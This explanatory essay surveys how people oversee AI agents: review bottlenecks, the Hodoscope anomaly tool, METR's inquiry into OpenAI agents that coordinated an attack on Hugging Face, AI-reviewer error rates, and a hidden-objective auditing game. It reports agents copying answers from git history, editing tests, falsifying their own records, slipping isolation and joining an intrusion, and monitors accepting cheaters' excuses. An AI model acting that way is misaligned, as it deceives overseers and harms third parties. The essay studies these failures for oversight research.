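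They also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, and agents are taking over that routine work from juniors. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment at the companies they studied, but junior hiring could have fallen while the total stayed level.

### What companies have done so far

The company studied by He and colleagues fits the prediction fairly well. Its people couldn't read all the code, so it let about a third of pull requests through without a human reviewer. However, 84% of all pull requests had an automated review, so at most 16% had no review of either kind. Catalini and colleagues would object that an AI reviewer tends to share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and so gives false confidence. If they are right, the 16% understates the problem, though the reverts and follow-up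 fixes don't show any harm yet.

Chen and Stratton's companies fit it much less well. On average they waited longer, sent more work back and put more of their staff on review, as companies do when they still insist on checking. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used automated review in some form, but AI reviewers took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). A month later, AI reviewers took part in 84% of pull requests at the company with an unlimited budget for AI tools. That company may be an early example of what others will do, or it may just be unusual.

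Some projects that receive more contributions than they can review have started accepting fewer. *The Final Bottleneck* describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops taking contributions for a while. An open-source project can do this easily because it has no obligation to strangers, but a company that has just told its engineers to double their output will find it harder to tell them to slow down.

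There is also plenty of anecdotal evidence. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, reports that directors began describing review as the bottleneck in January 2026, and that automated review tools have boomed since February. This is good evidence that managers are worried about review, but weaker evidence that review stops them from releasing more, because a queue of unread pull requests is easier to see than a shortage of good ideas for features.

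### Other explanations for the gap

The clearest evidence against a hard limit is that the company He and colleagues studied hit its target. Its output of merged code doubled while the number of reviewers grew by half, which could not have happened if human review had set a fixed limit. Many new repositories and a workforce keen on AI made success more likely, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. But it does show that a company can raise the limit if it is willing to change how it reviews code.

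The study doesn't show whether customers got more as a result, because its data didn't include releases or completed features. The other two studies measure finished work but have much less information about how each team reviews. A proper test of whether review is the bottleneck would require a company to add reviewers to some teams but not others, then count what each team delivered.

Until someone does that, several other explanations remain possible. Jellyfish points out that many teams were waiting for requirements, design decisions or coordination with another department, none of which faster coding speeds up. Engineers may also have spent the time they saved on more thorough testing or tidying up old code, which is valuable but doesn't produce new features. Jellyfish adds that some companies use AI only for low-risk maintenance.

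Delay could also explain some of the missing releases. Autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, and Quartz notes that code written today may not ship for weeks or months. If delay is the cause, the gap should narrow as the tools become established, but so far each new generation of tools has widened it.

The need for human review also varies a lot with the kind of work. In July 2026, a single engineer supervised a fast port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. A port is unusually well suited to delegation because the old version already defines what the new one should do, whereas a team building a new feature has no old version to compare it with. Tests written for the old version can often run on the new one, and where they are inconclusive, an engineer can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. She still has to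 worry about behaviour that no test covers, but R can be small even when the amount of code is enormous.

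## Searching thousands of agent records for unexpected behaviour

When a company's staff can't read everything its agents do, software can search the records. The software might apply a rule, such as flagging any run that deletes a file, or it might be an AI reviewer told to look for cheating. Both work best on faults that somebody has already described. If an agent does something wrong that nobody has thought of, no rule covers it, and an AI reviewer may miss it.

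This happened with a form of cheating on SWE-bench. Most software projects use a system called git, which stores their earlier versions, and the command "git log" lists the changes. A mistake in the set-up had left the human fix for the problem in the project's history, and some agents used git log to find it instead of solving the problem themselves. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one of these commands to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether the agent had done anything suspicious. Its response described the command as "a routine investigation step". Once they had described the trick, the model flagged the problem immediately. They tested only one action and one model, so the result doesn't show how often AI reviewers make this mistake. The mistake is understandable, since programmers often run git log for legitimate reasons.

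The three researchers had seen a related problem while studying reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. AI monitors frequently accepted a cheating agent's justification when it was sophisticated, though the researchers gave no figure. They suspect this happens because agents and monitors are trained in similar ways. They concluded that a person should make the final decision about new kinds of cheating, and that software should help that person find what to read.

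### An unusual action as a clue

A fault that nobody has described may still be unusual. Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions while entering invoices into a company's accounts.

| Action | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Open an invoice | 400 | 390 |
| Look up a supplier | 300 | 290 |
| Enter an amount | 300 | 270 |
| Copy last month's entry | 0 | 50 |

Copying makes up only 5% of agent B's actions, so someone reading them at random would have to read about 20 to find an example. But copying is the only thing B does more often than A, so comparing the two agents would reveal it. They would still have to find out why B does it. Copying is harmless if the supplier charges the same amount every month, but the accounts are wrong if B copies because it can't read the new invoices.

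Nobody has sorted the actions in real records into kinds. Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, first splits each record into single actions, meaning tool calls and their results. A language model then summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. The summaries leave out the names of files, projects and functions so that the tool groups actions by what the agent was doing rather than by project. Reading part of a file, for example, should become something like "read lines from a source file" in any project.

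Next, another model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and summaries with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard technique called t-SNE then reduces each list to two numbers, so every action becomes a point on a flat map, near similar actions.

At each place on the map, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions are packed and calculates

difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups.

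In the invoice example, if we use shares of actions to approximate density, copying scores 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 for agent B, and opening an invoice scores 0.39 − 0.40 = −0.01. Hodoscope colours the positive areas red and the negative ones blue. A person clicks on points in the red areas and reads the original actions.

She can also follow a suggested reading order. It starts with the action that has the largest difference. Each later suggestion is the action with the highest score, which is a weight based on the action's difference multiplied by its distance on the map from the nearest action already on the list. Without the distance, the reader of agent B's records might have to go through all 50 copied entries before seeing anything else.

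### Five inflated scores

Zhong and colleagues tried Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. Its one new discovery was in Commit0, which removes most of the code from a real project and asks an agent to rewrite it. They compared 15 models and saw a cluster of git commands that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the others. When they read some of these actions, they found that the agent was searching the project's history for the original code and copying it back.

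The benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the affected models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, apart from rounding, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 passed five fewer tasks and each of the other four passed two fewer. A difference of two tasks can easily arise by chance between runs, so the size of those four drops is uncertain. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because 163 of its 940 actions used the old history. Both MiniMax models also took more than 3.5 times as long once they could no longer copy.

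The trick was already known, because people had caught agents using git log on SWE-bench. A simple rule that flagged the command would have found it on Commit0 too, if anyone had applied it there. Hodoscope found it without such a rule, but the people reading the actions it highlighted had a good idea of what the command could mean.

The other two benchmarks tested whether the tool could find cheating that researchers had already documented. On SWE-bench, the tool highlighted the git commands of a model called iQuest-Coder-V1. On ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass the tasks only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's behaviour on these tasks with its behaviour on ordinary versions of them, and found several kinds of cheating, including changing the tests and adding special cases to the code. In one example, a test required a strange result when a function received the same input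 twice, so the agent made the program remember earlier calls.

Each investigation took less than ten minutes of human reading and no more than 12 actions. Other users would probably need longer, since the researchers designed the tool and two of them had helped create ImpossibleBench. They didn't test the tool with anyone else.

### How much reading it saves

To measure the saving, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for recognising clear cases of cheating, then counted how many actions a person would read before reaching the first such case.

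| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group's actions that were clear cheating | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Actions read at random | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| Actions read with Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Actions read without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |

Hodoscope reduced the number of actions to read by a factor of 6 to 23, which can save a lot of time when actions are long. On SWE-bench, an action and its output averaged 11,000 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. At 240 words a minute, reading 29 of them in full would take more than three and a half hours, while reading three would take about 23 minutes. Processing all 11,855 actions on that benchmark cost about $35, or a third of a cent each, and older, weaker models performed nearly as well.

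The last row shows that the comparison, the method's main idea, made a clear difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating was rarest. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers found cheating almost as quickly when they switched off the comparison and suggested actions from the densest parts of the map. On SWE-bench, the summaries mattered much more. Without them, the first example came after 31 actions, no better than reading at random.

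The count also assumes that the reader recognises cheating on sight. Someone who thinks git log is routine, as Claude did, could read the relevant action and miss the cheating. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, only about one of the first 20 suggestions was a clear case, although the strict rules may have missed other kinds of cheating.

### Flaws that don't stand out

If every agent cheats in the same way and equally often, the difference is zero and nothing turns red. Hodoscope found the Commit0 flaw even though at least five models had exploited it, because MiniMax-M2.5 exploited it much more than the rest. A company that runs a single agent has to compare it with something else, such as an earlier version or the same agent on different work. Even then, a fault that both versions share won't stand out. A fault that happens in only one run probably won't form a visible cluster either.

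The summaries can also hide a flaw. Leaving out names helps to group similar actions, but sometimes the name matters. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file, the summary may show only that it read a customer record, just as it would for the right file. The reader can still click through to the original text, but has no reason to.

Hodoscope also looks at actions one at a time. The web assistant that guessed a child's ticket price then used the guess in an ordinary calculation, which would have appeared among all the other calculations. If an agent makes an assumption in its reasoning and never uses a tool to check it, there may be no unusual action to find.

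Most of the differences that stand out will be harmless. For example, one model may tend to debug differently from another. Zhong and colleagues deliberately let the reader decide which differences matter.

### Starting from a description

A person who finds a new kind of cheating can describe it to an AI reviewer, but this can make the reviewer worse at catching cheating. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes picking six examples from ImpossibleBench and added them to the reviewers' instructions, which already warned against taking an agent's claims at face value. They measured the chance that a reviewer would rate a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one. With the examples, this chance rose from 62% to 68% for GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, but fell from 97% to 93% for the much better GPT-5.4-mini. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-5.4-mini caught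 58% of cheating runs, down from 86%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it concentrate on those tricks.

Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is designed for people who already have some idea of what they are looking for. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that a user describes a behaviour informally, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Docent turns the description into explicit criteria for deciding whether a record contains the behaviour, and human experts can comment on those criteria. This helps because people often disagree about what words like "sycophancy" mean.

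Suppose a company uses Docent to look for cheating by its coding agents. The criteria might cover editing a test or writing code that works only on the test's inputs. According to Transluce's documentation, an AI reviewer applies the criteria to one record at a time, and a second step can group the results by cause. But if nobody thought to include a criterion about copying old answers from the project's history, an agent that did this could pass as honest.

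Zhong and colleagues say that Docent requires the user to have a behaviour in mind, whereas Hodoscope helps her find out what to look for. That distinction is now less sharp, because Transluce also offers an AI agent that answers open questions, such as why an agent fails on a particular benchmark. The user can check each claim in the AI's report against the runs behind it, but this won't show her what the AI missed.

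Transluce's investigator agents test a model with new inputs instead of searching old records. Given a set of criteria for a behaviour, they learn by trial and error to write inputs that make the model show it. In one case, an investigator played a distressed user and got a model to recommend self-harm. If the behaviour is very rare, almost every attempt fails and the investigator has little to learn from. Schwettmann describes a solution that samples answers from a second model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the first model's tendency to show the behaviour. This bound gives the investigator a smoother signal of its progress.

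Like the adversarial searches in simulators, this shows that a failure can happen but not how often it will. Schwettmann says Transluce is building simulated users to help estimate that frequency, and that developers with real user data can measure the behaviour directly.

### Too many records to read

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cyber-security benchmark found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR used the records to try to find out what the agents were doing and why.

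Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 240 words a minute would take nearly 68,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. If all three had worked 12 hours a day, they would have had about ten minutes per record, and they also had to interview OpenAI's staff and write up their findings.

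METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per record. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published account. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier said a full investigation, including how the behaviour arose in training, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and at first the investigators could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check suggested that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity.

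For the third visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 records, including every run on the benchmark that mentioned the main message board. This time the investigators found the likely author of 99 out of 100 messages, so they could be 95% confident that agents missing from the records wrote no more than about 4.7% of the messages. But many of the records had gaps, and METR estimates that they contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

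### AI agents reading about AI agents

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators chose 12 behaviours, such as deceiving people or trying to warn them. For each one, the agents went through every record, listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of others, and wrote a report. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with parts of the records, mostly parts the agents had picked out. But the agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had time to read only a little of some of them.

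Like any search that starts from a description, theirs could miss behaviour that the description didn't capture. Some agents had learned to falsify their own records, replacing the command they had run with a different one. An early search for deception missed this. The investigators came across examples while following up its results, then wrote a new search specifically for tampering. It found false entries in at least 96 records, about 7% of the total, but still missed some by the agent that had started the message board. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. METR can't rule out more serious ones, because successful tampering might leave no trace in the record.

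The investigators also asked an AI agent to look through the records for anything interesting. It found some real conflicts between agents, but many of its claims were wrong. Comparing groups, as Hodoscope does, would have needed different data. More than 90% of the agents active on the board around the time of the attack took part, so the attack wouldn't have stood out among them. The natural comparison would have been with agents that never found the board, but OpenAI had chosen the records to include agents that did.

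METR says its AI readers were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the agent had permission from the message board, but that permission came from other agents. Hodoscope's researchers had noticed the same readiness to accept excuses.

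### Why the agents joined the attack

According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark would score them. Many of their tasks were impossible, and they had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed a program would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they hoped to find information about that program at Hugging Face. As far as METR knows, OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

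The evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. AI readers labelled each agent's motives from its written reasoning, and an agent could have several. They labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. They also labelled about two-thirds as wanting access or passwords they could share, and 21 as wanting to help their peers.

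Nearly all the agents had both of the leading motives, so those counts hardly show which was more important. METR's conclusion relies more on separate labels for each agent's main motive. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or gain access to the scoring, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted the records for a reason other than finding a solution. The labels also depend on the agents' stated reasons being the real ones, and they describe only agents that joined after the attack had started.

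METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand, and that it didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail. Checking just 20 random labels against the agents' reasoning would have helped. If someone had done this and found no mistakes, they could have been 95% confident that at most about 14% of the labels were wrong. Even if all of those mistakes had favoured the scoring motive, that motive would still have been slightly more common than the search for solutions.

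## AI reviewers: what a check costs and which errors survive

METR's investigators relied on AI readers without knowing how often those readers mislabelled an agent's motives. A company that uses an AI reviewer to check all its agents' work needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong, so it can decide whether a person still has to check the work too.

The simplest AI reviewer is a single call to a language model, which receives the task, the agent's result and perhaps a list of criteria, and answers whether the result is acceptable. If a report gives a company's revenue as 100 million and the call doesn't include the accounts, the model can judge only whether that figure is plausible. A more elaborate reviewer is itself an agent. It can open the accounts, redo the sum or run the code, and use what it finds to choose its next check. This takes more time and money, but it can expose errors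 that rereading the report would not.

### Two error rates

Suppose 20 of 1,000 pieces of work are flawed. A reviewer that accepts everything is right 98% of the time and catches nothing. Another reviewer catches 16 of the 20 but also flags 5% of the good work, which is 49 pieces. It is right only 94.7% of the time, yet most companies would rather have it. Its missed-flaw rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. A company needs both figures, because a missed flaw can reach customers while a false alarm wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. (The minutes do add up, since three in four of this reviewer's warnings are false.)

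Missed flaws are harder to count. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses the same proportions to show why. An ordinary sample of 100 pieces of work contains about two flawed ones, so a single miss changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A tester can instead pick 40 flawed, 40 borderline and 40 routine pieces and reweight the results to match normal work, but she first has to find the 40 flawed ones. Measuring how often reviewers agree can't replace this test, because two reviewers that pass everything agree 100% of the time and catch no flaws.

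### Twenty dollars a review

In March 2026 Anthropic launched Code Review, an automated reviewer for pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25. Several agents read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of fault. According to Anthropic's support page, a further step tests their findings against what the code actually does and drops likely false alarms. The tool then comments on the lines concerned, and a person still decides whether to approve the change.

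Anthropic uses the tool on nearly all its own pull requests. Before it did, 16% of them got substantive review comments, and now 54% do. In one case, a one-line change that looked routine would have stopped people from logging in to a service, and the engineer who wrote it said they wouldn't have caught it. Anthropic also reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool.

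The last figure measures false alarms, not missed flaws. Suppose a month's pull requests contain 100 flaws, and the tool reports 40 of them and nothing else. If engineers mark none of its findings as incorrect, the figure is zero, even though the tool missed 60 flaws. The step that drops doubtful findings may lower this figure but make the tool miss more flaws, because some doubtful findings are real. The figure probably also understates false alarms, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

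The rise from 16% to 54% is also hard to interpret. More changes get comments, but Anthropic's post doesn't separate the tool's comments from people's or report how many led to a fix.

Some developers doubted that the price and the 20-minute wait would be practical for teams with many pull requests, according to InfoQ (2026). The wait seems a minor problem where pull requests already take a week or more to merge, as they did in Chen and Stratton's companies. The price matters more. At the company that doubled its output, developers averaged 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing every one would cost roughly $660 to $1,100 per developer. The company was spending $856 per developer on Claude Code in total. Its pull requests were mostly small, which should lower the price. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review has to save 12 minutes of reading or repair to pay for itself, which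 is not much if it catches real bugs.

### Ten attempts and a checker

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, measures what an AI reviewer adds when no better model is available. The same model does the work and checks it, without seeing the right answers. The team used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 on office tasks such as legal memos, financial spreadsheets and code changes.

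The model first attempts each task ten times. Suppose the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Some attempts use a draft report and give 100 million, while others use the final report and give 120 million. All of them label the figure as dollars. One part of VeriHarness, the disagreement resolver, looks for differences like this and tries to settle them using the files. Here the version history shows that the final report replaced the draft. Another part, the consensus challenger, looks for mistakes that all the attempts might share. It checks the source and finds that the company reports in euros.

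The two parts work separately and write down their evidence. A fresh copy of the model then reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it. No attempt had the right answer in this example, so choosing the best one without correcting it would have failed.

| Average score on five benchmarks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten | 47.5 | 50.4 |
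| Reviewer with access to the files but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts every time | 62.7 | 63.1 |

About half of the gain from choosing came from access to the files, and the rest from the procedure. VeriHarness still achieved less than a third of what perfect choosing would have.

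Choosing one of ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Claude. Correcting the chosen attempt as well roughly tripled the cost. These figures exclude the cost of producing the attempts. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts add around $40 to a task, much more than the check costs.

The best result was on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, where Claude's success rate rose from 35.8% to 47.5%. At these prices, each additional success cost very roughly $400, and Claude's attempts probably cost more than average. That may be cheap for a task that would take a consultant a day. But more than half of the finished work still failed, so a person would have to check all of it.

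### Errors that every attempt shares

Zhang and colleagues also broke Claude's APEX-Agents answers into 1,692 claims, such as figures or legal conclusions. The ten attempts disagreed on 775 of them. At least one attempt was right on 74% of the disputed claims, while the most common answer was right on 47%, which explains why voting helped so little.

All ten attempts gave the same answer on the other 917 claims, and 34% of those answers were wrong. This means all ten shared the same wrong answer on about 18% of all claims. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, all ten would be wrong on only about 0.1% of claims. The benchmark's grader is also a language model, so some of the shared errors may be grading mistakes, but the grader would have to be very bad to account for most of them.

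Choosing between attempts adds almost nothing when they all agree. On tasks where all ten attempts gave the same answer, VeriHarness's choice scored 0.6 points above the average attempt, compared with 6.1 points where they differed. Only the challenger can find an error that all the attempts share. It never rejected a claim that all ten had right, but it also upheld claims that all ten had wrong. In about 70% of those cases, it had checked an earlier result that was correct, and the error came in a later step.

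Suppose all ten attempts add up a firm's costs correctly and then divide by the wrong year's revenue. The challenger correctly adds up the costs again, gets the same total and reports that the figures are correct, but it never checks the revenue. The 70% describes only the errors that got through, so it doesn't show what fraction of the shared errors the challenger caught.

The same problem affects a company that pays for a second AI reviewer to back up the first. Suppose each misses 20% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the first misses 200 flaws in 1,000 and the second misses a fifth of those, so 40 (4%) get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, all 200 get through and the second review is a waste of money. Each reviewer's miss rate is 20% in both cases, so the company can't tell from those rates alone which case it is in.

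The truth is probably in between. Suppose neither reviewer can detect 100 of the 1,000 flaws, and each independently misses one in nine of the other 900. Each still misses 200 in total, but only about 111, or 11%, escape both. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce that to 10.1%, and adding more would never reduce it below 10%.

The unanimous errors support Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots, at least when the same model does the work and the review. A reviewer from another company might share fewer of those blind spots, but VeriHarness didn't test one.

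### Looking at the machine instead of the record

Giving the reviewer evidence that the agent didn't have or didn't use can reduce shared errors. In the failed pizza order, for example, checking the cart would have exposed an error that wasn't visible in the agent's record.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that takes this approach with agents that operate phones and computers. It first searches the machine to learn where the relevant program keeps its data, then writes a list of requirements. To check that a note was saved, for example, it can take a new screenshot and also open the stored file to look for the text. It treats the agent's statement that it finished as a claim to check, which should make it harder to mislead than the AI monitors that accepted cheating agents' excuses.

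VeriCUA accepts a run only when evidence supports every essential requirement, and it rejects a run when at least two separate checks show that a requirement has not been met. Otherwise it abstains. The researchers compared it with a single call to the same model, treating the result of each benchmark's official test as the right answer. In the table, abstentions count as not accepted.

| Environment | Failed runs accepted, single call | Failed runs accepted, VeriCUA | Good runs not accepted, single call | Good runs not accepted, VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA abstained |
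|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15% | 8% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Desktop computer | 28% | 14% | 25% | 29% | 22% |
| Scientific software | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 30% |

VeriCUA cut missed flaws by at least half in all three environments, but it was clearly better at accepting good work in only one of them, the phone. When it reached a decision, it was right 89% to 95% of the time, so a company could act on those decisions and send the undecided runs to a person. With scientific software, that person would still have to check 30 of every 100 runs.

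Abstaining works only while the machine is still available. When VeriCUA has only a stored recording and can't reach a verdict, it falls back on the model's initial judgment from before it investigated. This happened with 23% of recordings on one web benchmark. On a set of especially hard recordings, VeriCUA was 70% accurate, which is better than the simpler reviewers but not good enough to replace a person.

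### Deciding which rules a program can check

A program can compare two dates almost instantly and gives the same answer every time, so it makes sense to save AI reviewers for questions that a program can't settle, though somebody has to sort the questions first. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. A program that tried to check this might pass any disclosure that mentioned a conflict.

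An agent in a bank or a hospital may face thousands of such rules, so it would be convenient to have a model sort them into those a program can check and those that need judgement. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions this way. The models agreed almost perfectly on the easy conditions (kappa 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance (kappa 0.20 to 0.50).

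Their mistakes also went in different directions. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on the regulations, where it wrongly assigned only 1% of the judgement questions to a program, but on the rules of a working credit agent it wrongly assigned 71%. Those rules often mention a database field, which makes it look as if a program could check them. Under one rule, for example, the agent must not record a customer's consent unless the customer explicitly gave it. A program can read the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the program would only confirm what the agent had written.

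Using a program only when all four models agreed that a condition was checkable worked well on the regulations, where 97% of the conditions they agreed on were checkable. But this approach found only about a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the credit agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, only 83% of the rules they agreed on were checkable. Since 67% of all the agent's rules were checkable, unanimous agreement improved on that base rate by only 16 percentage points.

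Rhodes then had a model write a check for each rule and compared the check's verdicts with those of an AI judge. He concludes that agreement with the judge proves nothing, because the judge can share the models' blind spots. But the data suggest that agreement is slightly informative. Among rules in the lowest band of agreement, 56% were truly checkable, compared with 79% in the highest, though the share did not rise steadily in between. Much of the apparent success came from rules on which the judge always gave the same verdict.

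He therefore tested the checks without asking another model. To pass, a check had to read only information that the agent couldn't write, change its answer when that information changed, and keep its answer when harmless wording around it changed. On the credit agent's rules, 20 checks passed, and 3 of them were wrong. Under unanimous agreement, 41 had passed, and 7 of them were wrong. The error rates are almost the same, so the stricter test mostly sent more rules back to the AI reviewer.

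The study has other weaknesses. The four models are old, a model chose many of the answers counted as right, and only 24 of the credit agent's rules needed judgement. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later wrongly assigned 92% of those 24 rules to a program, so the problem doesn't seem to disappear with newer models.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An AI reviewer could save a person a lot of reading by identifying the step that caused a run to fail. Two benchmarks from 2025, *TRAIL* and Who&When, made this ability measurable. Who&When has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and for each one the reviewer must identify the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

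The simplest method from 2025 gives a model the whole record and asks it to name the step that caused the failure. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with three models from 2026, this method found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of the Who&When records. Always naming the first step, without reading the record, does about as well, with 16% accuracy on one part of the benchmark, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

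DeFA first maps which steps used results from earlier ones, then traces a suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one record, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, compared two rankings at step 16 and gave a wrong count at step 19. The table was right, but the comparison had left out *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA picked step 16 as the source of the error. It found the exact step in 52.7% of Who&When records with its best model and came within three steps in 71.7%. It needed about nine model calls per record.

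It found the exact step only 17.2% of the time on records of 33 to 130 steps, where a person most needs help.

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues found the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 records. The benchmark's designers made 12,326 failed runs by inserting a single error into each, according to *CatchBench* (2026). Each run therefore has a clear right answer, but the error may be easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined the two agent systems in the benchmark that record their reasoning. A simple classifier that looked at each step by itself found the inserted error in 95% to 100% of cases. For one system, the last step with recorded reasoning was the faulty one 99.7% of the time.

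A real failure may have no single step whose correction would have saved the run, and 81% of the records in *TRAIL* contain more than one error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models look worse than they are because the benchmarks accept only one answer where experts would accept several. That is a reasonable complaint, given how often human annotators disagree about the same records, but it doesn't explain why accuracy drops so far on long records. All these methods start from a run already known to have failed, so they can't help with a flaw that nobody has noticed.

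### Better models and the same blind spots

AI review is likely to get cheaper. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two models in VeriHarness, gained slightly more from choosing than Claude, at little more than a third of the price. Reviewers can also improve without a new model. Zhang and colleagues let Claude study past failures and revise a human-written list of things to check, which added 6.8 points on a held-out set of APEX-Agents tasks and 3.7 on spreadsheets. One of the new instructions was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the attempts, the mistake the challenger had been making.

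A blind spot can shrink, but Claude learned about this one from a grader that had the right answers. A company would have to pay experts to provide right answers for at least a sample of its own work.

A stronger model doesn't always make a better reviewer. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model behind VeriCUA with a stronger one, its accuracy on the hard recordings rose from 70.4% to 73.1%. With the same change, one of the simpler reviewers gained 0.4 points and another lost 0.7. These simpler reviewers still had the same limited evidence, and a stronger model can't make up for information missing from the recording.

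In the example with two reviewers, suppose both improve until they miss only the 100 flaws that neither can see. Each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 10%, but the share of flaws that gets past both falls only from 11% to 10%. If the company drops human review because the individual miss rates improved, it may end up with more undetected flaws than before.

A company can test without much expense whether a second reviewer is worth paying for. It can plant 100 known flaws in otherwise good work, run both reviewers and count how many flaws both miss. If each reviewer misses 20, a joint count near 4 means that the second is worth paying for because it catches most of the flaws that the first misses, while a count near 20 means that it adds almost nothing. The result applies only to the kinds of flaw that the company planted.

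## A model with a concealed objective, and the teams sent to find it

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model itself and see whether inspectors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue an objective it would not admit to, then asked four teams to work out what the objective was. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

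An audit like this inspects the agent itself rather than a single result or record, and the model's own answers are unreliable if it has learned to hide something.

### Training a model to keep a secret

Companies often train chat models with a reward model, a second network trained on people's ratings to predict which answers they will like. The chat model learns to write answers that score well. If the reward model is biased, the chat model can learn to exploit the bias. For example, if the reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate, the chat model can learn to add chocolate to a soup recipe. The hidden objective was to exploit such biases.

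In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, following the same three stages as the original. In the first stage, they trained the model on computer-generated documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and country populations.

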